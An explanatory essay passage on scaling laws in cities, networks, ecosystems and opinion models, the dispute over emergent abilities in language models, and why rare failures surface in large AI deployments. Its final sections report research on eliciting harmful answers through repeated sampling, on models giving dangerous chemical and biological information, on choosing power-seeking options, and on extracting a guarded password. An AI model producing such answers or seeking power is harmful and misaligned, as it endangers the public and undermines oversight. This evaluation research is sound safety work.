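In his book *Scale*, West later argued that companies, like animals, scale sublinearly, so their growth slows and they eventually die, while cities usually survive. The growth equation supports only part of this. An exponent below 1 implies that a company has a maximum size, but the company could stay at that size forever. The conclusion that it dies requires another premise, such as that a company without a surplus can't survive a shock or a change in its market. The argument also assumes that each company scales sublinearly over time, which a comparison of large and small companies doesn't establish.

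### Where does a city end?

Unlike an animal, a city has no obvious boundary, so researchers have to choose one. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, tested how much this choice matters in England and Wales. They started with 8,850 small electoral districts and joined neighbouring ones whose population density was above a threshold. They then added districts where more than a certain share of commuters travelled to the resulting city. By varying both thresholds and the minimum population, they produced over 20,000 versions of the map.

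Most quantities scaled linearly with population under every definition of a city. Total income, a standard example of superlinear scaling, stayed nearly proportional to population throughout. Patents were an exception, but their exponent depended on where the boundaries were drawn and which towns were included. Patents grew faster than population when towns needed at least 10,000 people to be included, but the exponent was no longer distinguishable from 1 when the minimum was 50,000. Some places with more than 180,000 people had no patents in a decade, while Cambridge had far more than its size would suggest.

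Badly drawn boundaries don't seem to explain the result, even if the law concerns labour markets. Arcaute and colleagues included maps with the usual 30% commuting threshold and got much the same result. They also tried the official European definition from the 2007 paper, which covers only 21 cities in England and Wales, and didn't find the expected pattern. A better defence of the law is that England and Wales may be unusual. The researchers point out that London dominates the whole country's economy, which makes it hard to divide the country into separate cities.

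City boundaries have changed the results elsewhere too. In France, larger cities have more manufacturing jobs per person under one official definition of a city and fewer under another. Ribeiro and Netto give a similar example for carbon emissions, where small cities appear to emit less per person with one set of boundaries and large cities appear to emit less with another. For such quantities, a claim that size raises or lowers the amount per person means little unless it specifies how cities are defined.

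### The choice of statistical model

Even with fixed boundaries, it can be hard to tell an exponent of 1.1 from an exponent of 1. *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (Depersin and Barthelemy, 2017) summarises a study of this problem, *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (Leitão et al., 2016). Leitão's group could not reject a linear relation in many cases that earlier papers had called superlinear, and the result depended heavily on what they assumed about random variation between cities. The usual method counts New York and a town of 60,000 as one point each. A method that gives more weight to large cities, or allows small ones to vary more, can produce a different slope and a wider confidence interval.

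A close fit is weaker evidence for a particular scaling law than it seems. The 2010 paper reported that population alone accounts for 93–96% of the variation in income and output between US metropolitan areas. But a city with ten times as many people has roughly ten times the income whatever the exact exponent, so nearly any rule close to proportionality would fit well. The dispute is over the small remaining difference in income per person. An earlier reanalysis by Cosma Shalizi in 2011 found that the data on income and output were not enough to distinguish a power law from other curves.

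Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias describe how averages can produce a false size effect. Suppose incomes vary so much that a few very rare people earn most of the total. A small city will probably have none of these people, while a large city will probably have some, so average income rises with city size even if residents don't interact and all draw their incomes from the same distribution. In the common lognormal model, where the logarithm of income follows a bell curve, this happens when ln N is less than σ²/2, where N is the city's population and σ is the standard deviation of log income.

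For a city of 100,000 people, σ would have to exceed 4.8. A person one standard deviation above the median would then earn about 120 times the median, and ordinary wages are far less unequal than that. The effect therefore can't explain the wage results, but it could matter for something like patents if a few inventors or firms produce most of them.

### Who moves to large cities?

Large cities might have higher wages because of who lives there. If productive people and firms prefer large cities, output per person will rise with city size even if being in a large city makes no one more productive. Economists call this sorting. A natural advantage such as a port can have a similar effect by both attracting residents and raising productivity.

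The best way to separate these causes is to compare the same workers' wages before and after they move to a larger city. According to Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias, economists broadly agree that productivity in rich countries rises with city size with an exponent of about 0.04, or nearly 3% for each doubling. Estimates of the exponent are much higher for China (0.19) and Africa (0.17). They also found that average wages in US metropolitan areas in 2020, unadjusted for sorting, rose by 4.0% per doubling. That is already less than half the 9% that the 2007 wage exponent implies, although the year and the measure of wages differ.

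These estimates still show a benefit from size, but a smaller one, and they cover only wages and productivity. Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias point out that crime and disease also rise with city size, and that the standard economic explanations, such as better matching of workers to jobs, are unlikely to explain this. This is the best argument for a more general mechanism, such as the number of contacts between people, though different people may also move to cities for different reasons.

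### Comparing cities and following one city

Nearly all these exponents come from cross-sectional scaling, which compares many cities at one time. Longitudinal scaling follows one city as it grows and can give a different exponent, just as comparing tall and short adults doesn't show how a child grows. Yet the 2007 paper makes a longitudinal claim when it says that scaling relations predict what a city should be like "as it gains or loses population".

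Depersin and Barthelemy tested such a claim with annual data on the number of car commuters and the total hours lost to congestion in 101 US cities from 1982 to 2014. They got an exponent of 1.23 when they compared the cities in 2014 alone, and 1.36 when they pooled all 3,333 observations. Either figure suggests that a growing city will have somewhat more delay per driver.

Hardly any city followed the pooled law as it grew. The cities fell into three groups:

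- In about 30% of them, delay rose along a single power law, but the average exponent was 2.46. Only two of these 31 cities had an exponent below 1.5.
- In about 40%, the exponent changed abruptly at some point. It averaged 5.35 before the change and 1.32 after it.
- The remaining 30% or so had no common pattern. Some changed slope two or three times.

If the number of commuters in a city increases by half, the pooled exponent predicts that total delay will rise by 74%. At the rate Bakersfield, California, followed over the period, delay would grow to more than 3.5 times its original level. At Albuquerque's rate after its slope changed, delay would rise by only about 20%, so each driver would lose less time than before.

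Population was therefore not enough to predict delay, even for a city with a known starting point. Akron and Albuquerque once had the same number of commuters and the same delay, but then developed differently. Depersin and Barthelemy call this path dependence, because delay depends on a city's history as well as its present size. In Birmingham, Alabama, delay per driver and distance driven per commuter both stopped rising in 1998. The researchers offer the change in distance as a partial explanation that does not work for every city.

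The slope tended to change when drivers were losing about 39 hours a year to congestion, but the number of commuters at that point varied widely. This suggests that congestion, rather than city size, prompted the change, perhaps because people moved or changed how far they drove.

The number of drivers grew by a factor of 1.2 to 6, which is a narrow range for estimating an exponent. Traffic delay is also only one quantity, and it is unusually changeable.

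### Why the two exponents differ

Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, worked out how the two exponents are related. Let x be the logarithm of a city's population. Over a short period, treat the logarithm of the urban quantity as a straight line, α + βx, where β is the city's own exponent and α sets its level. Fitting one line across all the cities at a given date then gives the cross-sectional exponent

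β_T = ⟨β⟩ + Cov(x, α)/Var(x) + Cov(x, (β − ⟨β⟩)x)/Var(x),

where ⟨β⟩ is the average of the cities' own exponents, Var is the variance across cities and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The second term is positive if larger cities tend to have higher levels α. The third depends on whether the cities' own exponents differ systematically with size. The cross-sectional exponent equals the average city's own exponent only if these two terms are zero or cancel out.

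An invented example shows how the exponent found by comparing cities can differ from the exponent for a single city as it grows. A city of 100,000 people covers 20 square kilometres, and a city of a million covers 100. Each keeps the same density as it grows, so its area doubles when its population doubles, and its own exponent is exactly 1. But the larger city was denser to begin with, with ten times the people on five times the land, so comparing the two gives a cross-sectional exponent of 0.70. A planner who relied on that figure would expect a city that doubled its population to need 1.62 times its current land, when it would actually need 2 times.

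Marquis and Barthelemy found much the same pattern in 19 real cities. Comparing the cities with one another gave exponents between 0.5 and 0.7 for area against population. Within each city, area grew roughly in proportion to population, though in some cities the density changed once as they grew. Power laws fitted to individual cities gave exponents that averaged 1.06 but ranged from 0.5 to 1.8.

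The gap for wages was in the same direction but much larger. Across 363 US metropolitan areas, the cross-sectional exponent was steady from 1969 to 2015 and was 1.13 in 2006, while the average of the cities' own exponents was usually between 4 and 5. The formula reproduced the cross-sectional exponent well in each case, but this is weak evidence for any theory of cities, because the formula follows from the algebra of fitting a line. The size of the extra terms is more informative.

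### The defenders' reply

Bettencourt and other colleagues had replied to earlier versions of this objection in 2020. Their point, as Marquis and Barthelemy describe it, is that a city's own exponent mixes the effect of size with everything else that changes over time. Wages rise over the years even in cities that don't grow. If wages at a given city size rise by a fraction η each year and a city's population grows by a fraction γ, its own exponent will be about

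β_T + η/γ.

If β_T is 1.15 and wages at a given size rise by 4% a year, a city growing by 1% a year has an exponent of 5.15, and one growing by 4% a year has an exponent of 2.15, although size has the same effect in both. The exponent can be arbitrarily large for a city that barely grows. Very high exponents for individual cities may therefore reflect the passage of time more than the effect of size.

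One detail in the 2026 results supports this reply. The average of the cities' own wage exponents closely matched the cross-sectional exponent only in the period right after the 2008 financial crisis. The formula above predicts this match if general wage growth slowed sharply then. Studies that remove the national trend have also found some agreement between the two kinds of exponent. Among more than 5,000 Brazilian cities, the adjusted exponents for economic output clustered around the cross-sectional one, though those for water network length did not.

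Marquis and Barthelemy object that this agreement appears only after researchers remove a trend estimated from the whole system of cities. That adjustment is reasonable for isolating the effect of size, but it doesn't help predict what will happen to a particular city, where other things will change too. It also can't explain away the results on land area, because many cities kept a fixed density for decades and had no steady trend to remove.

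Defenders can also read the law more narrowly, which avoids most of the problem. The 2010 paper uses the scaling law as a baseline for what is typical of a city of a given size, and ranks cities by how far they depart from it. New York's income, for instance, is only slightly above the level expected for its size. These departures persist for decades, so a city that is rich for its size tends to stay that way. In *Urban scaling theory* (2025), Lobo, Bettencourt and Ortman say that people have misunderstood the nature and purpose of their research. But Bettencourt has not given up the broader claims. On the podcast Mindscape in 2026, he argued that ideas from network theory can explain the apparently universal exponents of cities much as they explain those of organisms.

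The narrower reading is compatible with all the findings of Depersin, Marquis and Barthelemy, because it doesn't predict how any one city will change. But it can't support the growth equation, in which b must be the exponent of a single city over time. So the cross-sectional data, however accurate, don't support the warning that cities must innovate ever faster to avoid collapse.

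## When does growth produce a sudden change?

The scaling laws for animals and cities describe gradual change, but growth can also push a system past a threshold where it changes suddenly. Researchers have simple models of this for networks, ecosystems and groups that follow a majority. In all of them, adding members leads to the sudden change only if it increases some other quantity. Some apparent thresholds, however, come from how researchers score a system. Machine-learning researchers have argued since 2022 about whether scoring explains the sudden gains of larger language models.

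### Random networks

Suppose each pair of members in a group of N is linked with the same small probability p, independently of the other pairs. Each member then has z = p(N − 1) links on average. A cluster is a set of members who can all reach one another by following links.

Suppose the probability p that any two members are linked is 0.001, regardless of the group's size. A group of 500 then has about 0.5 links per member. Most members have no links, and the rest are in small clusters. A group of 2,000 has about 2 links per member, and roughly 80% of members are in one connected cluster.

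To see why, start from one member and follow the links outward. They lead to z others on average, each of those leads to about z more, and so on. If z is below 1, the chain dies out. If z is above 1, it can keep growing until it takes in a large share of the group. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) derives this threshold from an equation for S, the share of members in the large cluster. A member is outside the cluster only if none of its links leads into it, which in a large group has probability e^(−zS). Therefore

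S = 1 − e^(−zS).

This equation always has the solution S = 0, and it has a second solution only when z is above 1. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* shows that a member outside the large cluster belongs, on average, to a fragment of 1/(1 − z + zS) members. The table applies both formulas to a link probability of 0.001, though they are exact only for very large groups.

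| Members | Links per member | Share in the large cluster | Average fragment of a member outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | none | 2 |
| 900 | 0.9 | none | 10 |
| 1,100 | 1.1 | 18% | 11 |
| 1,500 | 1.5 | 58% | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 80% | 1.7 |

According to *Random graphs as models of networks*, the share of members in the large cluster rises smoothly from zero as the group grows past the threshold of 1,000, so a graph of it bends sharply there but doesn't jump. Physicists call this a continuous phase transition. The rise is still steep, since a group only 10% above the threshold already has 18% of its members in the cluster.

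A group can also grow forever without reaching the threshold. If the link probability falls as the group grows, so that p = c/N with c constant, each member has about c links on average. *Introduction to graphs* places the transition at c = 1, whatever N is. A group of a million members with an average of half a link each therefore stays in fragments, as a group of 500 would.

Real networks usually have some members with far more links than others. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* gives a more general condition for a large connected group to form in such networks: members must have, on average, more others two steps away than one step away. A few very well-connected members can make this true even if the average member has less than one link, so the average number of links is not always enough to tell whether such a group exists.

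### May's stability condition

Ecologists once thought that ecosystems with more species and more interactions were more stable. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited* (Thorne, 2026) traces part of this belief to Robert MacArthur, who observed in 1955 that food webs with more alternative pathways for energy were steadier. In 1970, computer simulations by Gardner and Ashby suggested that larger systems with more interactions were less stable, and in 1972 Robert May gave a general mathematical argument for the same conclusion.

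May considered n species in balance. Each species, if it were alone, would return to its usual numbers after a disturbance, and all of them would do so at the same rate, which he set to 1. He then let the species affect each other at random. Any one species affects any other with probability C, called the connectance. The effects are as likely to be helpful as harmful, and their typical strength is σ (the standard deviation). For large n, the system almost certainly returns to balance after a small disturbance if

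σ√(nC) < 1,

and almost certainly doesn't if the left side is above 1.

With a strength of 0.25 and a connectance of 0.1, a system of 100 species scores 0.79 and is stable, while one of 200 species scores 1.12 and is unstable. The limit for stability is 160 species.

The square root arises because the effects of other species partly cancel. Each species is affected by about nC others, some pushing its numbers up and some down. The sum of nC random pushes of size σ is typically about σ√(nC), so the condition compares this combined push with each species' own tendency to recover.

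May's proof uses the eigenvalues of the matrix of interactions. Each eigenvalue gives the rate at which one pattern of disturbance grows or fades, and the system is stable only if all the patterns fade. Without interactions, every pattern fades at rate 1. Random interactions spread the rates out, so the slowest pattern fades at a rate of only about 1 − σ√(nC). In the example, this rate is 0.21 for 100 species and 0.03 for 150, so the larger system takes more than six times as long to recover. With more than 160 species, at least one pattern grows.

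Instability here means only that the species move away from that particular balance. Some may die out, but the calculation doesn't predict where they end up, because it covers only small disturbances around a single point of balance.

### Real ecosystems are not random

Large ecosystems do exist, so something in May's assumptions must fail in nature, as he expected. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes his model as a null model and "something of a polemic", meant to make ecologists look for the features that keep real systems stable. May himself suggested one such feature, division into blocks. In one example, a 12-species system with a connectance of 15% had almost no chance of being stable, but organising its interactions into three separate groups of four species raised the chance to 35%.

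Many critics objected that real species don't interact at random. A fox benefits from rabbits but harms them, for example, so the two effects have opposite signs. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2011) worked out how the condition changes when every interacting pair is of the same type. The last column of the table applies their conditions to a strength of 0.25 and a connectance of 0.1.

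| Type of interaction | Condition for stability | Largest stable system |
|---|---|---|
| Random | σ√(nC) < 1 | 160 species |
| Predator and prey | σ√(nC) < 2.75 | about 1,210 |
| Half competition, half mutual benefit | σ√(nC) < 0.61 | about 60 |
| Mutual benefit only | σ(n − 1)C < 1.25 | about 50 |

The random, predator-prey and half-and-half systems have effects of the same average size, with as many positive as negative. They differ only in how the effects pair up. When predators multiply, they eat more prey, and the fall in prey then brings predator numbers back down. When two species benefit each other, growth in one leads to more growth in the other. If all the effects are positive, they can't cancel, so their total grows in proportion to the number of species rather than its square root.

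Thorne expresses the refined condition with a correlation ρ between the two effects in a pair:

σ√(nC)(1 + ρ) < d,

where d is the rate at which each species recovers alone. The closer ρ is to −1, the larger a stable system can be. In the published version of their paper, Allesina and Tang (2012) concluded that predator-prey systems can be stable at any size if the pairs are coupled tightly enough.

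Stability fell, however, when Allesina and Tang made their model more realistic by arranging predators and prey as in standard models of food webs. In one set of simulations, systems with random interactions were stable up to 72 species, and predator-prey systems with no further structure were stable up to 482. With the "niche" model, a realistic food web, the limit was 202.

Later theorists have changed other assumptions. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) lists several changes that can break May's limit, such as division into modules and interactions whose effect depends on population size. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) argues that May's argument is incomplete even for random systems, because in some of them stability rises with size without any special structure.

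Thorne replaces random matrices with a test for a particular system. The test splits the effects that the two members of a pair have on each other into a shared part and an exactly opposite part. In the simplest version of the test, only the shared part can cause instability. If every predator gained exactly as much as its prey lost, the shared part would be zero and the system would be stable however many species it had. Thorne therefore proposes asking which structures let a system stay stable as it grows, rather than whether large systems are unstable.

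### Groups that follow the majority

The Curie-Weiss model is a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the rest. It also works as a model of opinion. Suppose that each member of a large group supports one of two options and reconsiders from time to time. Let m be the average opinion, which is 1 if everyone supports option A, −1 if everyone supports option B and 0 if the group is evenly split. A member who reconsiders chooses A with probability

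½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly members follow the majority. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they always join the larger side. This is a mean-field theory, which means that it replaces each member's many partners by their average.

Take a group in which 60% support A, so that m is 0.2. If β is 1.2, a member who reconsiders has a 62% chance of choosing A, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.9, the chance is 59%, so the majority tends to shrink. The group settles at an opinion that reproduces itself, which requires

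m = tanh(βm).

At β = 0.9 the only solution is m = 0, and no lasting majority forms. At β = 1.2 the even split is unstable, and the group settles at an average opinion of about +0.66 or −0.66, an 83% to 17% split. Nothing in the model favours A over B, so the winning side is random, as is the orientation of the large molecules in Anderson's series.

The threshold is at β = 1. As in the random network, the change is continuous but steep. At β = 1.05 the average opinion is already about 0.37, which corresponds to a majority of more than two to one.

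The number of members doesn't appear in the equation. Physicists usually make each partner's influence shrink in proportion as the group grows, which keeps β the same. If each partner instead added a fixed 0.001 to β, a group of 900 would have no lasting majority and a group of 1,200 would have a strong one. But when De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) fitted this model to groups of AI agents in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, they found that for most language models, β eventually fell as the group grew.

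### What has to grow along with the group

In each model, the threshold applies to a quantity other than the number of members. Whether a growing system crosses it depends on how that quantity changes with size.

| Model | Quantity with a threshold at 1 | Growth that crosses the threshold | Growth that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | links per member, z | every new member may link to all the others | each member keeps the same number of links |
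| May's ecosystem | total coupling, σ√(nC) | every new species may affect all the others | each species keeps the same number of partners |
| Curie-Weiss | pull of the majority, β | every new member adds to the pull | members respond only to the average |

For example, if each species in May's model affects only ten others at a strength of 0.25, the total coupling is 0.79 whether there are a hundred species or a million. A system's critical size, if it has one, therefore depends on how its members connect. The same applies to AI agents if they behave at all like these models. Each agent gains links as the system grows if it can read every other agent's messages, but not if the developer limits it to ten partners.

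The models also suggest that a small trial can give some warning. The average fragment in the random network grows from 2 members to 10 as the group grows from 500 to 900, before any large cluster forms. May's ecosystem recovers more slowly as it approaches the limit. But a tester would see these signs only by measuring fragments or recovery times at several sizes. Someone who checked only whether the ecosystem was stable would get the same answer at 100 species and at 150.

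### Jumps produced by the measure

A score can change suddenly even when the system changes gradually. Suppose a task has ten steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If the chance of getting each step right is p, the chance of completing the task is p^10.

| Success rate per step | Average number of failed steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
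| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of completed tasks stays near zero and then climbs rapidly, even though the number of failed steps falls steadily from the beginning. A small test exaggerates the contrast. With a success rate of 0.5 per step, a test of 100 tasks has about a 91% chance of finding no completed task, which looks like a complete lack of ability.

The steep curve is accurate, though. Users who need all ten steps to be right care about the share of completed tasks, and that share does rise from 11% to 90%. The count of failed steps is more useful for forecasting because it improves visibly before the share of completed tasks does.

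### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic is central to a long argument about model scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They called these abilities emergent, following Steinhardt and Anderson, and described the typical pattern as a phase transition, in which performance stays close to random guessing up to some critical scale and then rises well above it.

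GPT-3, for instance, began to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those of 70 to 280 billion did much better. In another test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design, later passed at 540 billion.

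The scale at which an ability appeared differed between models. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better than guessing, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data might be one reason. They concluded that emergence probably depends on many related variables, including size.

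Wei and colleagues themselves also noted that scoring an answer as correct only if every character matches could make small gains look like a jump. On six of their tasks, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer rose with model size even while the official scores stayed flat. But they considered the scoring method at best an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which don't require the model to write a long answer.

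In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, the Stanford group whose objection Stanford HAI reported, argued that sudden jumps come mainly from how ability is measured. Their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, assumes that the chance p of getting each token (a short piece of text) right rises smoothly with model size. The chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is then about p^L, as in the ten-step task. The researchers acknowledged that errors in neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the formula still gave curves like the published ones.

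They tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that included many of the claimed examples. More than 92% of these used one of two all-or-nothing scores, an exact match or a multiple-choice grade.

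Schaeffer and colleagues responded to the point about multiple-choice questions by attributing the jumps to the multiple-choice grade. With two options, a model gets no credit if it gives the right answer a probability of 0.49, and full credit if it gives it 0.51. The Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, would change only from 0.26 to 0.24. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

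### Replies to the mirage argument

Other researchers still found jumps after changing the measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, using both the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. Performance still stayed flat until pre-training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell to a specific level, then began to improve. The threshold was in loss rather than the number of parameters, so here too, size seems to matter only because loss changes with it.

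*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes some of the statistics in the mirage paper. One of the mirage paper's tests for emergence divides the total gain in score by the median change in score between one model size and the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the last step a jump. This flaw weakens the finding that few measures show emergence, but not the arithmetic results, which didn't use that test.

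A different objection is that the abilities are not new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who attributed the abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (a model's use of examples in its prompt). This claim is about what the abilities consist of, so it could be right whether they appear gradually or suddenly.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

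Recent work looks for sudden changes inside models rather than in their test scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that strict scoring can create false jumps, but also reports sudden changes in continuous internal measures.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs that differed only in their random starting values. In one task, a model is given the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. The researchers tracked the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure of the kind Schaeffer's group recommended. That probability stayed very low for much of training, then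 rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next.

The time of the jump varied at random between runs. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the missing ability. This is good evidence that the model had changed internally, and not just in its score.

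This still differs from the kind of threshold that Wei and colleagues described, because the jump happens during the training of one model, not at a particular model size. Size affects how likely a run is to succeed and how soon it does. Baherwani and colleagues cite similar results by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who found that on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail entirely, depending on their starting values. Averaged over many runs, such results could give a smooth curve even though every model had jumped. Neither a smooth average nor a steep score is therefore enough to show whether the underlying change was gradual or sudden.

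These models are tiny by 2026 standards and the tasks are simple, so the result may not extend to the abilities that started the debate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes emergent abilities as appearing suddenly at a certain scale, though it adds that others dispute the suddenness. The mirage argument explains many of the early examples well, especially in arithmetic, but it doesn't explain the jumps during training. Like Steinhardt's examples, all of this evidence concerns the model and its training, not the scale of deployment.

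## Why do failures appear in large deployments that small tests missed?

A deployment can produce failures that its testers never saw, even if the model stays the same and its copies never interact. More queries give rare failures more chances to happen. Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same inputs, so their failures cluster instead of averaging out.

### Rare failures and clean tests

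Suppose a model fails at random on one query in 100,000. If every query has the same small chance p of failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in N queries is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is close to 1 − e^(−pN).

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

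A failure that occurs about once in 100,000 queries has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but it will almost certainly appear in a million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that behaviour nobody observed during development will become prominent once the public uses a model.

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 3/N, a test of N queries would find no failures only about 5% of the time. A clean test of 1,000 queries is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million queries. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 queries without a failure. Even then, the limit holds only if the test queries are a random sample of what users will send and the testers can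 recognise a failure.

Language models add a second source of chance because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request and the randomness switched off, between 0.3% and 16.6% of requests got a harmful answer, depending on the model. With 10,000 random answers per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% of requests got at least one harmful answer. Two of the models had the same rate of 1.6% in the first test but reached 74% and 64% in the second.

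The higher figures may include false alarms, since another model judged the answers. If each request were sampled 10,000 times, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mistakenly flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests.

### Forecasting failures that a test did not find

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast such failures from a small test. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic. Their method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test records only whether one answer was bad, but the elicitation probability distinguishes a query that would fail once in a hundred tries from one that would fail once in a billion, even if neither failed in the test.

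Often, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. If 999 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer and one query has a 10% chance, that one query accounts for about 99% of the expected bad answers. A large deployment will probably include queries with higher elicitation probabilities than any in the test. The method therefore forecasts how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries.

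1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that would score higher. For the top score in a test of 1,000, this is about one in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a. Converting it back to a probability, e^(−e^(−ψ_n)), gives the forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

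The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. According to this theory, the highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which log S falls in a straight line. They chose it partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the best support for it is how well it fits the data.

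Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^(−4). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability above | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
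| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues measured the elicitation probabilities for two Claude models and their base versions. They divided the requests into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployments, and compared each forecast with the true value. In most of these experiments, a bad answer meant one specific harmful sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate.

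The forecasts covered three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the deployment. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers every query once. A log-normal method served as the comparison. It fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten.

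| Result | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk: average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency: average error, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk: average error, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were that close. However, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those outside the factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these misses were tiny in absolute terms, but a developer who relied on a single forecast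 could still be badly wrong. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

In a smaller experiment, closer to what developers want to know, Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times and counted answers that contained key information in any wording. The method's average error was 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked on behaviour nobody was trying to provoke, such as choosing power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions. Its average error in estimating the highest probability there was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.

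### When the test is not like the deployment

The forecast's most important limit is that it requires test queries and deployment queries to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by splitting one pool of queries, but in a real deployment, attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it. The researchers also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while a public service may get millions of times as many queries as its test contained.

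A small test can miss an important kind of query even when its queries come from the same distribution as the deployment's. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective at extracting the password, so a test of 44 prompts usually had none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. When the test had none, the line fitted to its ordinary prompts gave no information about the especially effective ones.

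They also tried the method on real prompts labelled toxic in a public dataset, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence about real use than the original experiments, in which a language model wrote the queries, but it covers only one dataset and one simple behaviour.

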